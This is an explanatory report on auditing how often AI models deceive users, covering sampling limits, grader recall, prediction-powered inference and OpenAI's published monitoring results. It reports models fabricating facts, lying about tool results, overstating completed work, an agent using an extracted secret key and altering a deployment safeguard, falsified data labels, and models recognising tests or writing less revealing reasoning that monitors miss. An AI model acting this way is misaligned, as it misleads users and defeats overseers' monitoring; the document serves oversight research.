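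For a sample of 300,000 transcripts in which reviewers find nothing, the limit depends on their recall:

| Recall | Upper limit on the deception rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 84% | 1 in 84,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 2,000 |

The recall in this formula must cover the whole judging process, including both the model grader and human review. If the grader catches 84% of deceptive transcripts and people then confirm 90% of those, overall recall is about 76%. As the first section's example showed, recall can be far lower for subtle deceptions than for clumsy ones, so a sample with no detected deceptions can support a much lower upper limit on the rate of clumsy deceptions than on the rate of subtle ones.

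False alarms make a sample with no flags less likely but do not weaken the limit, so such a sample is at least as reassuring as the formula implies.

### Why the GPT-5 monitor's precision does not carry over to traffic

The monitor that OpenAI used for GPT-5 had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% on a labelled internal set. In a large set of conversations representative of real use, the same monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5's reasoning model. The 81% precision depends on the share of deceptive conversations in the labelled set, so it may not apply to these flags.

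Suppose the set had 1,000 deceptive conversations and 1,000 honest ones. With a recall of 84%, the monitor would flag 840 of the deceptive ones. If those made up 81% of all flags, it would also have flagged about 197 honest ones, a false-alarm rate of about 20%. In real traffic, a monitor with that rate would flag about 20% of responses even if none were deceptive, but this monitor flagged 4.8%.

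So either deceptive conversations made up well under half of the labelled set, or its honest conversations were harder to judge than those in ordinary traffic. If the monitor's error rates were the same on the labelled set as on ordinary traffic, the 4.8% figure implies that at most about a fifth of the set was deceptive, and the 2.1% figure lowers that limit to about a tenth. If the honest conversations were unusually hard to judge, the error rates do not apply to ordinary traffic either.

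The Rogan–Gladen formula shows how much the unknown false-alarm rate matters. The table assumes a recall of 84% for both models:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | o3: corrected rate | o3: precision | gpt-5-thinking: corrected rate | gpt-5-thinking: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 100% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 80% | 1.3% | 53% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 60% | 0.1% | 5% |

The newer model deceives less often in every row, by a factor of between about 2 and 28. If the monitor's error rates are constant and it raises any false alarms, its precision is lower for the newer model, because it raises as many false alarms but catches fewer true cases. A single precision figure therefore can't fit both models.

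OpenAI could measure precision in traffic by having people reread a random sample of flagged responses. With 400 flagged responses from each model, the margin of error would be at most about five percentage points. Measuring recall in traffic would require a two-phase audit like the one described earlier.

### The GPT-5.5 monitor and the transcripts people rarely read

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested its monitor on real transcripts of its staff using coding agents. It ran the monitor ten times on each of the 21 transcripts it had labelled severity 3, and 97.6% of the runs rated the transcript 3 or higher. The 63 borderline transcripts received at least a 3 in 69% of runs and at least a 2 in 98.2%. The monitor's recall was 100% on the OAI-repo-sabotage test set and 99.1% on the BashArena test set.

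The 97.6% figure is encouraging but rests on only 21 transcripts, because rerunning the monitor on the same transcript measures its consistency and adds no new cases. Even if it had caught all 21 every time, an exact 95% interval for its recall would extend down to about 84%. An auditor can allow for this uncertainty by accepting a 2.5% chance of error in the recall and another 2.5% in the clean sample, which raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.4/n. Recall also depends on where the severity 3 boundary is drawn. If all 63 borderline transcripts counted as severity 3, recall over the resulting 84 transcripts would be about 76%.

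OpenAI also tested whether the monitor would detect kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had described to it. Researchers took transcripts of known kinds of misbehaviour, removed all or nearly all description of that kind from the monitor's instructions, and ran the monitor again. It still rated 95% of severity-3 traffic at least 2, but rated less than half of it 3. Since people mainly read levels 3 and 4, they would probably miss most of the severe cases of a new kind. The monitor could do worse in practice, because the test could use only kinds of misbehaviour that someone had already recognised.

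A random human check of lower-rated transcripts would show how often the monitor underrates severe deception. In an invented example, the monitor rates a million transcripts, giving 100 of them a 3 or 4, 2,000 a 2, and the rest a 0 or 1. Twenty of the transcripts contain severe deception of a new kind. In line with OpenAI's test, the monitor gives 8 of these a 3, 11 a 2, and one a lower rating. People who read only the transcripts rated 3 or 4 will find 8 of the deceptions and won't know about the other 12.

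If people also read a random 500 of the 2,000 transcripts rated 2, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 11. Each case they find represents four, so they can estimate how many severe cases the monitor underrated, but the estimate will be rough because there are so few cases. For levels 0 and 1, a random check can usually provide only an upper limit on the number of severe cases. Even if perfect reviewers found none in a sample of 3,000, there could still be almost 1,000 among the 997,900 transcripts at those levels. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their extra effort on level 2 and read a smaller random sample from the levels below.

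OpenAI says it is developing further monitoring stages that pass transcripts rated 1 or 2 to the next stage when they show new or unusual misbehaviour. This could find more cases than a random check of the same size. But the monitoring system would still choose which transcripts people read, so the results could not show how many severe cases it had underrated.

### Combining human and model labels

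Model graders can label every transcript in a sample, but they make systematic errors. People can label only a few, which gives an imprecise estimate of the deception rate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to combine the two kinds of labels. In each of the tasks it reports, confidence intervals computed from model predictions without allowing for their errors missed the true value.

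The method starts with the model's rate on a large sample and subtracts the model's average error, which the auditor measures on a small random sample that people have also labelled:

estimate = model's rate on the large sample − (model's rate − human rate on the small sample)

An auditor does not need to estimate recall and the false-alarm rate separately. If the human labels are correct and both samples are random, the estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the judging model is, though a poor model widens the confidence interval.

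*PPI++* (2023) refines the method by adjusting the weight λ that the model's labels receive:

estimate = human rate on the small sample + λ × (model's rate on the large sample − model's rate on the small sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the model's labels. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the model's labels are biased. In practice, the auditor usually uses the data to choose the λ that gives the narrowest interval.

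In an invented example, a model grader labels 100,000 agent runs and calls 5,150 of them deceptive. People and the model both label a separate random sample of 2,000 runs. The people find 102 deceptive runs. The model flags 86 of those and 21 honest runs, or 107 in all, so its rate on this sample is 0.25 percentage points too high. The original method subtracts that error from the model's 5.15% rate on the 100,000 runs, which gives 4.9%.

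| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Human labels needed for the same precision without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 5.1% | 4.1% to 6.1% | 2,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.9% | 4.2% to 5.6% | 3,800 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.9% | 4.3% to 5.5% | 5,000 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.78) | 4.9% | 4.4% to 5.5% | 5,700 |

The grader's uncorrected rate of 5.15% is close to these estimates because its false alarms and misses nearly cancel. They would not cancel if the audited model were more honest. If only 0.5% of runs were deceptive, the grader would still wrongly flag about 1% of honest runs, and its uncorrected rate would be nearly three times the true one.

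Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the original prediction-powered method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples whenever the judge is better than chance but imperfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as either. They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two AI models' answers. With human labels for 10% of the comparisons, PPI++ gave intervals that were about a third as wide as Rogan–Gladen's and contained the true value about as often as they should.

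Those judges were weak, so better judges would narrow the gap between the methods. Chen and colleagues simulated only rates between 10% and 90%, far above the likely rate of serious deception. Suppose 1 in 100,000 runs is deceptive, and a model judge catches 84% of deceptive runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Even with the best weight, its labels would reduce the variance of the human estimate by less than 1%. A random sample of 2,000 runs would contain no deceptive run 98% of the time, so it would provide almost no data on the judge's errors. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels a study needs, which reduce to the ordinary formulas when the model's labels are uninformative.

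When deception is rare, people should label a larger share of the flagged runs than of the unflagged ones, as in the two-phase design described earlier. Chen and colleagues outline a version of their estimator that allows this by dividing each human correction by the probability that a person would label that run, just as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights a sampled transcript.

#### Comparing two models

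Auditors can get by with fewer labels if they measure a grader's error rates on one model and use them to correct its results for another. This is risky if the second model deceives in ways that are harder to detect. Suppose an older model deceives in 1% of runs and the grader catches 84% of those, while a newer one deceives in 1.2% and the grader catches only 60%. If there are no false alarms, the grader flags 0.84% of the older model's runs and 0.72% of the newer one's. Dividing both by the older model's 84% detection rate gives 1% and 0.86%, so the newer model looks more honest although it deceives more often.

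Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data. The paper compared two models' answers to biology questions, using judges that assessed one model's answers much less accurately than the other's. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The resulting error grows as the judge gets weaker, because a mismatch between the judge's error rates on the two models has an effect proportional to 1 / (r − f). In one of Fiedler's simulations with a weak judge, the shared correction eventually gave worse results than no correction.

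Fiedler recommends measuring r − f separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. This requires human labels on transcripts from both models, which removes much of the expected saving from a shared correction. PPI++ already needs labels for each model, and it was comparatively stable in his simulations. An auditor comparing two models should therefore plan to have humans label a random sample from each, particularly if the newer model's training could have changed how it deceives as well as how often.

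## What samples of real traffic have found

OpenAI has published most of the available rates of deception in real use. They range from 4.8% of one model's responses to about 8 in 100,000 turns for one narrow kind of lie by a later model. Much of the difference comes from what OpenAI counted and how it chose the conversations, and only some of the figures come from random samples.

### From o3 to GPT-5.2

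The flag rates in the previous section, 4.8% of responses for o3 and 2.1% for a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking, come from OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card of August 2025. OpenAI calls the monitored conversations representative of real production data but does not say how many there were or how it selected them. A company can reasonably call a set representative because its topics and languages match those of the company's traffic, but the set could still contain too few long or difficult conversations.

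The totals mix serious and trivial cases. When OpenAI sorted the flagged responses by type, gpt-5-thinking had a higher rate than o3 for leaving out citations that its system prompt required, and a lower rate for every other type. In many of the missing-citation cases, it had no relevant source to cite. A monitor that applies the rule literally counts such a response as deceptive, although it probably misled nobody.

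OpenAI also gave both models tasks that were likely to tempt them into deception, and the rates were far higher:

| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model cannot overcome | 47% | 17% | 2.8 |
| Questions that need a broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 5.5 |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 9.7 |
| Representative conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 |

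The tests show how the models respond to impossible tasks, but not how often users set them. They also suggest a larger improvement than the monitor found in the representative conversations. This is unsurprising, because OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking to admit failure when coding tasks were impossible, tools were disabled or inputs were missing.

OpenAI measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, in which a company gives different models to different users at the same time. Sycophancy was less common with gpt-5-main (the faster GPT-5 model) than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI published only these relative changes, so readers cannot tell how common sycophancy was with either model.

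OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gives a deception rate of 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI calls significantly lower than GPT-5.1's rate and slightly lower than GPT-5's. Before the release, OpenAI ran chain-of-thought monitors over large samples of traffic from A/B tests. The traffic came from real use, and comparing models within one A/B test largely removes differences in what their users ask for. But OpenAI does not say how it drew the samples, and the people in a test may differ from those who use the model after release.

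Deception became less common in traffic with GPT-5.2, but in a test with missing images, the model was more likely than its predecessors to invent answers. OpenAI attributed part of this increase to prompts with strict format rules, such as an instruction to output only an integer, which left the model no way to say that the image was missing. An analyst who saw only that test might have concluded that the model had become more deceptive in general.

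A monitor may also flag fewer responses because the model's reasoning has become harder to interpret. OpenAI later found that GPT-5.2's chains of thought were somewhat less monitorable on average than GPT-5's. Suppose the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 84% of GPT-5's deceptions, so that GPT-5's true deception rate was 2.5%. If GPT-5.2 had the same true rate but the monitor caught only 64% of its deceptions, the monitor would flag the reported 1.6%. OpenAI does not report a drop that large, but a smaller one could explain part of the difference between the two models' reported rates.

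### The design of the June 2026 study

The study that Williams and colleagues published in June 2026 contains the most detailed of OpenAI's measurements. Its main purpose was to forecast a model's behaviour before release, but the researchers had to sample real traffic after release to check their forecasts. Their method, deployment simulation, replays old conversations with a new model:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
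2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any important ones to their list.
4. A separate grader for each kind of misbehaviour labels the replies. The share that it labels is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

For example, a user might have asked GPT-5.2 to look up a train time. The researchers delete GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 reply to the same message. If the new reply includes a search result that GPT-5.4 never received, the grader that checks for lies about tool use flags it. The user never sees that reply, and OpenAI learns of the problem before it releases GPT-5.4.

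The last step is a random audit of deployment traffic, with language models as reviewers. The study covers the "Thinking" versions of four models, which reason before they answer. It includes about 200,000 ChatGPT conversations each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from August 2025 to January 2026, and about 700,000 for GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March 2026, the second and third weeks after its release. All the rates apply to the filtered traffic described earlier, which leaves out business customers and coding agents, among others.

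Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised them on 20 April 2026, after making the replays more realistic. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. They then found and corrected two of their own mistakes. One was in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had recorded as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7. The wrong figure would have made the rate appear to rise more than fourfold under GPT-5.4, when it actually rose by about a fifth. Both corrections made the forecasting method look worse, which is some reason to trust the other figures.

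### How often GPT-5.4 misled ChatGPT users

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which these eight concern honesty or something close to it. The rates are per 100,000 assistant turns:

| Behaviour | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | States something as true although the chain of thought indicates that it is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
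| Misrepresenting work completion | Claims to have finished the task or answered the question without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
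| Claiming real-world experiences | Claims first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Confirmation hacking | Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming background work | Says that it is working in the background when it is not | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The first four behaviours account for more than 90% of GPT-5.4's labels in this table. One turn can have several labels, so adding the rates could overstate the share of turns with any of these problems. That share is at least 0.32%, the rate for fabricated facts alone, and at most 1.13%, the sum of all eight rates.

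Sampling error is small for the larger figures. If each of the 700,000 conversations supplied one graded turn, the graders found about 2,260 fabricated facts, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 per 100,000. For claims of background work, with about 58 cases, the margin is about 2 per 100,000. Errors by the graders could matter much more. If the grader for fabricated facts wrongly flagged one honest turn in 1,000, about 100 of the 322 cases per 100,000 would be false positives. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, but they acknowledge that these may be imperfect.

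Lying about tools rose most in absolute terms, from 65 to 207 per 100,000. In replays where GPT-5.4 replied to users' messages from GPT-5.2's conversations, its rate was 198. Those messages came from the same traffic as GPT-5.2's rate of 65, so a change in what people asked for can't explain the difference. GPT-5.4 is probably more inclined to lie about tools, unless the replayed tools failed more often than the real ones and gave it more opportunities to lie.

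The rate also depends on how often people need tools. If 30% of ChatGPT turns needed a tool and all the lies about tools occurred in those turns, the rate among them would be about 690 per 100,000. So the same model could have a much higher rate in a product where nearly every turn uses a tool.

### Calculator hacking and the accuracy of the forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists calculator hacking as a deceptive behaviour and describes it as using a calculator tool to avoid citations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour measured in GPT-5.1.

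The rate had fallen to 11.0 per 100,000 turns by GPT-5.2, and the forecast from the replays was that it would fall further, to 1.7, for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 35.2, 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about three.

Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of the forecasting errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real traffic, so any systematic difference in the rates had to come from the replay itself. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the replay. The team suspects the main problem was that it generated the replies with a different pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT, and it has since addressed this. If the replays had matched production perfectly, the largest forecasting error would have been about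 2.5-fold.

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's real rate changed at least 1.5-fold between models, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. But on the preregistered test for GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The forecast was closer than that assumption for only three of the eight behaviours in the table: lying about tools, confirmation hacking and claims of background work. The forecast for lying about tools was the most useful of these, because it came within 5% of the real rate after a threefold rise.

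A company that relied on the replays alone would have expected calculator hacking to almost disappear, and would have discovered the threefold increase only by sampling real traffic after release. Replays can give a company early warning of a behaviour, but it still needs random audits.

The study's automated audit was better at finding new kinds of misbehaviour, but there is very little evidence for this. When Williams and colleagues ran it retrospectively on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, so it would have revealed the problem before release. The same kind of audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but that result is evidence only about behaviours more common than the preregistered threshold of about 1 in 35,000. OpenAI says the replay method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

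### Changes from week to week

Rates typically varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, but the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

Some of the weekly movement was probably chance. The GPT-5.2 sample contains about 200,000 conversations from just over seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week. If the weekly rates came from that sample, a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would have appeared about three times in an average week, and chance could easily make that one or five. Fabricated facts would have appeared about 72 times, with a standard error of about 12%. Much larger swings in a common behaviour need another explanation, such as OpenAI's edits to system prompts or a change in what people were asking.

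The weekly comparison excluded GPT-5.4 because the data covered too little of its deployment. The rise in fabricated facts from 268 to 322 is larger than sampling error would normally produce, but it could still be ordinary variation between fortnights. The threefold rise in lying about tools is less likely to be ordinary variation, particularly because it also appeared in the replays.

### Coding agents and monitoring of all traffic

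OpenAI measures coding agents separately, using its employees' Codex runs. The June study replayed about 120,000 of these runs. Letting an unreleased model make tool calls on live systems would be dangerous, so a second language model simulated the tools' responses. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own earlier tasks this way, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real runs.

OpenAI replayed recent internal coding tasks with GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and with GPT-5.4. Its monitor rated 0.01% of final turns at severity 3 for each model and none at severity 4. GPT-5.5 had slightly more misbehaviour in several categories, nearly all of it mild. It also acted more often as though work that already existed was its own.

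OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar replay of 54,218 internal tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could use only tasks with at least one tool call and a workspace it could reconstruct, so these were not a random sample of all internal work. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 107 flags.

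OpenAI defines severity 3 as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The four examples it published for Astra all involve overreach, not lying. In one, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a safeguard that allowed deployment only from the main branch, then tried to deploy from a different branch.

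Misleading reports are more likely to appear at the lower severities, for which OpenAI's typical examples include overstated confidence and exaggerated success. The monitor rated 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's as severity 1 or 2. About one Astra task in seven received a mild flag of some kind, while fewer than one in 1,000 received a severe one.

The severe rate for Sol is more than 13 times the rate for GPT-5.5, but the two rates are not directly comparable. Between the two system cards, OpenAI increased the number of categories its monitor tracks from 6 to 11 and used different tasks. Severe misbehaviour may have become more common, or the monitor may have started to detect more of it. OpenAI could settle this by running the newer monitor on the old GPT-5.5 replays.

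Both companies that report figures for internal use also monitor real traffic on a large scale. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. It now monitors all of Astra's tool-using work, both for customers and inside the company, including training and evaluation runs. Anthropic has reported that its internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 found circumvention attempts and similar acts in under 0.01% of completions.

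Monitoring every transcript removes sampling error and is the only way to have a good chance of seeing an event that happens once in ten million transcripts. But it still produces only a count of flagged transcripts. Estimating how many cases the monitor missed requires a random audit of the unflagged ones.

Measuring per completion also makes Anthropic's rate look small, because a completion is only one output from the model. If 0.01% of completions contained a circumvention attempt and every agent run had 200 completions, up to 2% of runs could contain an attempt.

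### Why 4.8% and 0.2% cannot be compared

Someone who sees that o3 deceived in 4.8% of responses, and that GPT-5.4 lied about tools in 0.2% of turns, may conclude that OpenAI's models have become more than 20 times as honest. The table shows how differently the companies obtained these and the other rates:

| Models | Traffic | How chosen | Unit | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and gpt-5-thinking | Conversations resembling real use, 2025 | "Representative" set | Response | One chain-of-thought monitor | 4.8% and 2.1%, any deception |
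| GPT-5.2 | A/B tests before release, 2025 | Large samples, method not stated | Not stated | Several chain-of-thought monitors | 1.6%, any deception |
| GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT, March 2026 | Random sample of eligible turns | Final turn of excerpt | GPT-5 Thinking, one grader per behaviour | 0.01% to 0.32% for each behaviour |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Replays of internal coding, 2026 | Recent internal tasks | Final turn | Severity monitor | 0.01% each, severity 3 |
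| GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra | Replays of internal coding, 2026 | Tasks that OpenAI could reconstruct | Final turn | Severity monitor with more categories | 0.135% and 0.063%, severity 3 or higher |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's internal use, 2026 | Internal monitoring | Completion | Automated monitoring | Under 0.01%, circumvention and similar acts |

The 4.8% counts every kind of deception that the monitor recognised, including missing citations, while the 0.2% counts only one kind. A fairer comparison would use the share of GPT-5.4's turns with any of the eight labels, which is somewhere between 0.32% and 1.13%. Even then, the figures being compared come from different graders with different instructions. The difference in units matters less, because a response and an assistant turn are nearly the same thing, but it would matter a great deal in a comparison with a rate per conversation or per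 agent run.

OpenAI's two measurements of GPT-5.2 show how much the method matters. The system card gives a deception rate of 1.6%. In the June study, the model's eight rates add up to 954 per 100,000, so at most 0.95% of its turns had any of those labels. The traffic and the graders both changed, and the card's figure also includes reward hacking in general. Within the study, the sum of the eight rates rose by about a fifth from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, from 954 to 1,131 per 100,000. An analyst who instead compared the card's 1.6% for GPT-5.2 with the study's maximum of 1.13% for GPT-5.4 would conclude that deception had fallen by more than a quarter.

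Comparisons between models are therefore safest within a single row of the table, or within the June study, where one set of graders labelled all the traffic. OpenAI could make its system cards comparable by keeping a random sample of old transcripts for as long as its privacy rules allow and running each new grader on that sample.

Companies cannot be compared in this way. OpenAI appears to be the only one that has published rates of deception from a random sample of its customers' traffic. Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 covers internal use and a different set of acts. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published anything comparable, so outsiders cannot tell whether their models deceive users more or less often than OpenAI's. This puts the company that publishes at a disadvantage, because a measured rate of 1% can look worse than no published rate.

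### Everyday misrepresentation and strategic deception

The June study defines its eight behaviours by what a reply misrepresents. None of the definitions requires the model to have its own goal or to adapt its behaviour to avoid notice. For example, the purchasing assistant in the first section, which claimed a registry check it never made, would count as lying about tools. Most of the cases counted in these rates are probably of that everyday kind, although Williams and colleagues do not report how many involved a strategy.

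These counts may include or miss strategic deception. If an agent cheated on a task and disguised the result, graders might label it as misrepresenting work completion. It would then be among the 259 cases per 100,000, with nothing to distinguish it from a lazy shortcut. If its chain of thought did not mention the cheating, the graders might not label it at all. The published rates are therefore neither an estimate of strategic deception nor an upper limit on it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting strategic behaviour often depends on reasoning that reveals the model's intent. This is a bigger problem for Astra, which OpenAI found less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

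The closest thing to a measurement of strategic behaviour is severity 4 on OpenAI's coding monitor, the rating for a harmful act that seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says that only false positives and artificial tests have ever triggered it. Astra's 54,218 replayed tasks produced no severity 4 flags. If the monitor detected every such plan, that result would put a 95% upper limit of about 1 in 18,000 on how often they occur in tasks of that kind. If it detected only 10% of them, the limit would be about 1 in 1,800. The monitor's detection rate for plans that a capable model is trying to hide is unknown.

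## What a random audit can show about deception built to go unnoticed

A model that deceives strategically may behave well whenever it recognises a test, so passing tests is weak evidence that it is honest. A random audit largely avoids this problem because it uses transcripts of real users' requests, with nothing planted in them. Auditors choose the transcripts only after the model has finished the work, so it can't single them out for better behaviour.

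### How much real conversations look like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it. To measure it, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each as real traffic or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of about 300,000 real conversations. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real conversations seemed to involve users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

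If a model judged its situation this accurately and deceived only when it believed the use was real, it would have an opportunity to deceive in about 1% of traditional tests at most, but in about 95% of real conversations.

The classification figures show what GPT-5.2 can work out when asked, which may differ from what it considers while working, so Williams and colleagues also searched its chains of thought. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 26.8% of transcripts from tests for scheming. These rates probably underestimate how often it thought it was being tested, since a model can think so without writing it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares a new model's stated awareness of being tested across safety tests and deployment traffic, includes the same caution.

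Newer models are better at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models try to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

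Replays of old conversations are closer to real use than traditional tests, but a model may still detect a difference. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so part of the gap may come from Astra itself rather than the replay.

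Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own tests of Astra, with 41.1% at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. This objection would apply less to a random audit of Astra's real traffic.

### A model that assumes it is always watched

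A model can suspect that it is being tested even when it is handling real traffic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. An audit of real traffic removes environmental causes, such as an unconvincing fake company, but an unusually high-stakes job may still make an agent suspicious.

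This does not bias the audit's estimate for the traffic it covers. If suspicion makes the model more honest on high-stakes jobs, users with those jobs get more honest work, and the audit's estimate correctly reflects that.

The result may not predict how a model behaves outside the audited traffic. A model may assume that it is always watched, and for Astra this would be nearly correct, since OpenAI monitors all of its tool-using work. The audit would then measure how the model behaves under observation, but not what it would do if it believed that nobody kept a record, for example on a customer's own servers. Transcripts from those servers are also the most likely to be missing from the sampling frame.

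An auditor could look for such a difference by comparing conversations in which the model reasons about oversight with those in which it doesn't. Williams and colleagues found such reasoning in 0.12% of GPT-5.2's real conversations, or about 360 of 300,000. At the model's overall rate of 268 fabricated facts per 100,000 turns, those 360 conversations would contain about one. An auditor would have to search far more traffic for the comparison to show anything.

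### Deception that survives a deep review

A model might deceive only in rare situations. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. If situations like the one in the first 10,000 runs made up 1 in 100,000 real transcripts, and Astra behaved the same way in them, about 1 transcript in 59 million would contain a falsified label. An auditor would need a random sample of about 176 million transcripts for a 95% chance of drawing at least one with a falsified label.

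A random audit may select a deceptive transcript and still miss the deception, because the transcript can look honest even to a careful reviewer. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does poor work on AI safety research. A reviewer who sees only the model's actions would struggle to tell whether it was holding back or lacked the ability, and there may be no false statement to check against a tool record. The model's reasoning might settle the question, so it matters how much that reasoning reveals.

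OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models'. Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information, has more control over what it writes, and can do more without writing any reasoning. The evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to try. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) nevertheless concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

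Harder-to-read reasoning also makes the two models harder to compare. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received fewer than half as many severe flags as Sol, but OpenAI's monitor judged the tasks from the chain of thought. If both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor's recall for Astra would have to be less than half its recall for Sol. A gap that large seems unlikely for destructive actions, which OpenAI says are often incriminating even without the reasoning, but more plausible for lies and deliberate underperformance.

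A clean sample of n transcripts puts an upper limit of 3/(n × r) on the rate of deception, where r is the reviewers' recall. If reviewers catch only 1 in 100,000 deceptive transcripts, a clean sample of 300,000 gives a limit of 100%, because every transcript could be deceptive and reviewers would still have a 5% chance of finding nothing. If nobody knows the recall for well-hidden deception, a clean sample sets no upper limit on how common it is.

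### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Using several AI reviewers raises recall only if they miss different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models' mistakes overlap on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

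Models from the same company made more similar errors, but choosing a reviewer from another company does not solve the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises.

When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The same could happen in an audit like the June 2026 study, in which GPT-5 Thinking graded the other GPT-5 models. If a later model gives a plausible but false excuse for skipping a test, a grader with similar training may accept it. This is an extrapolation, because choosing a wrong exam answer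 is a different task from recognising a lie.

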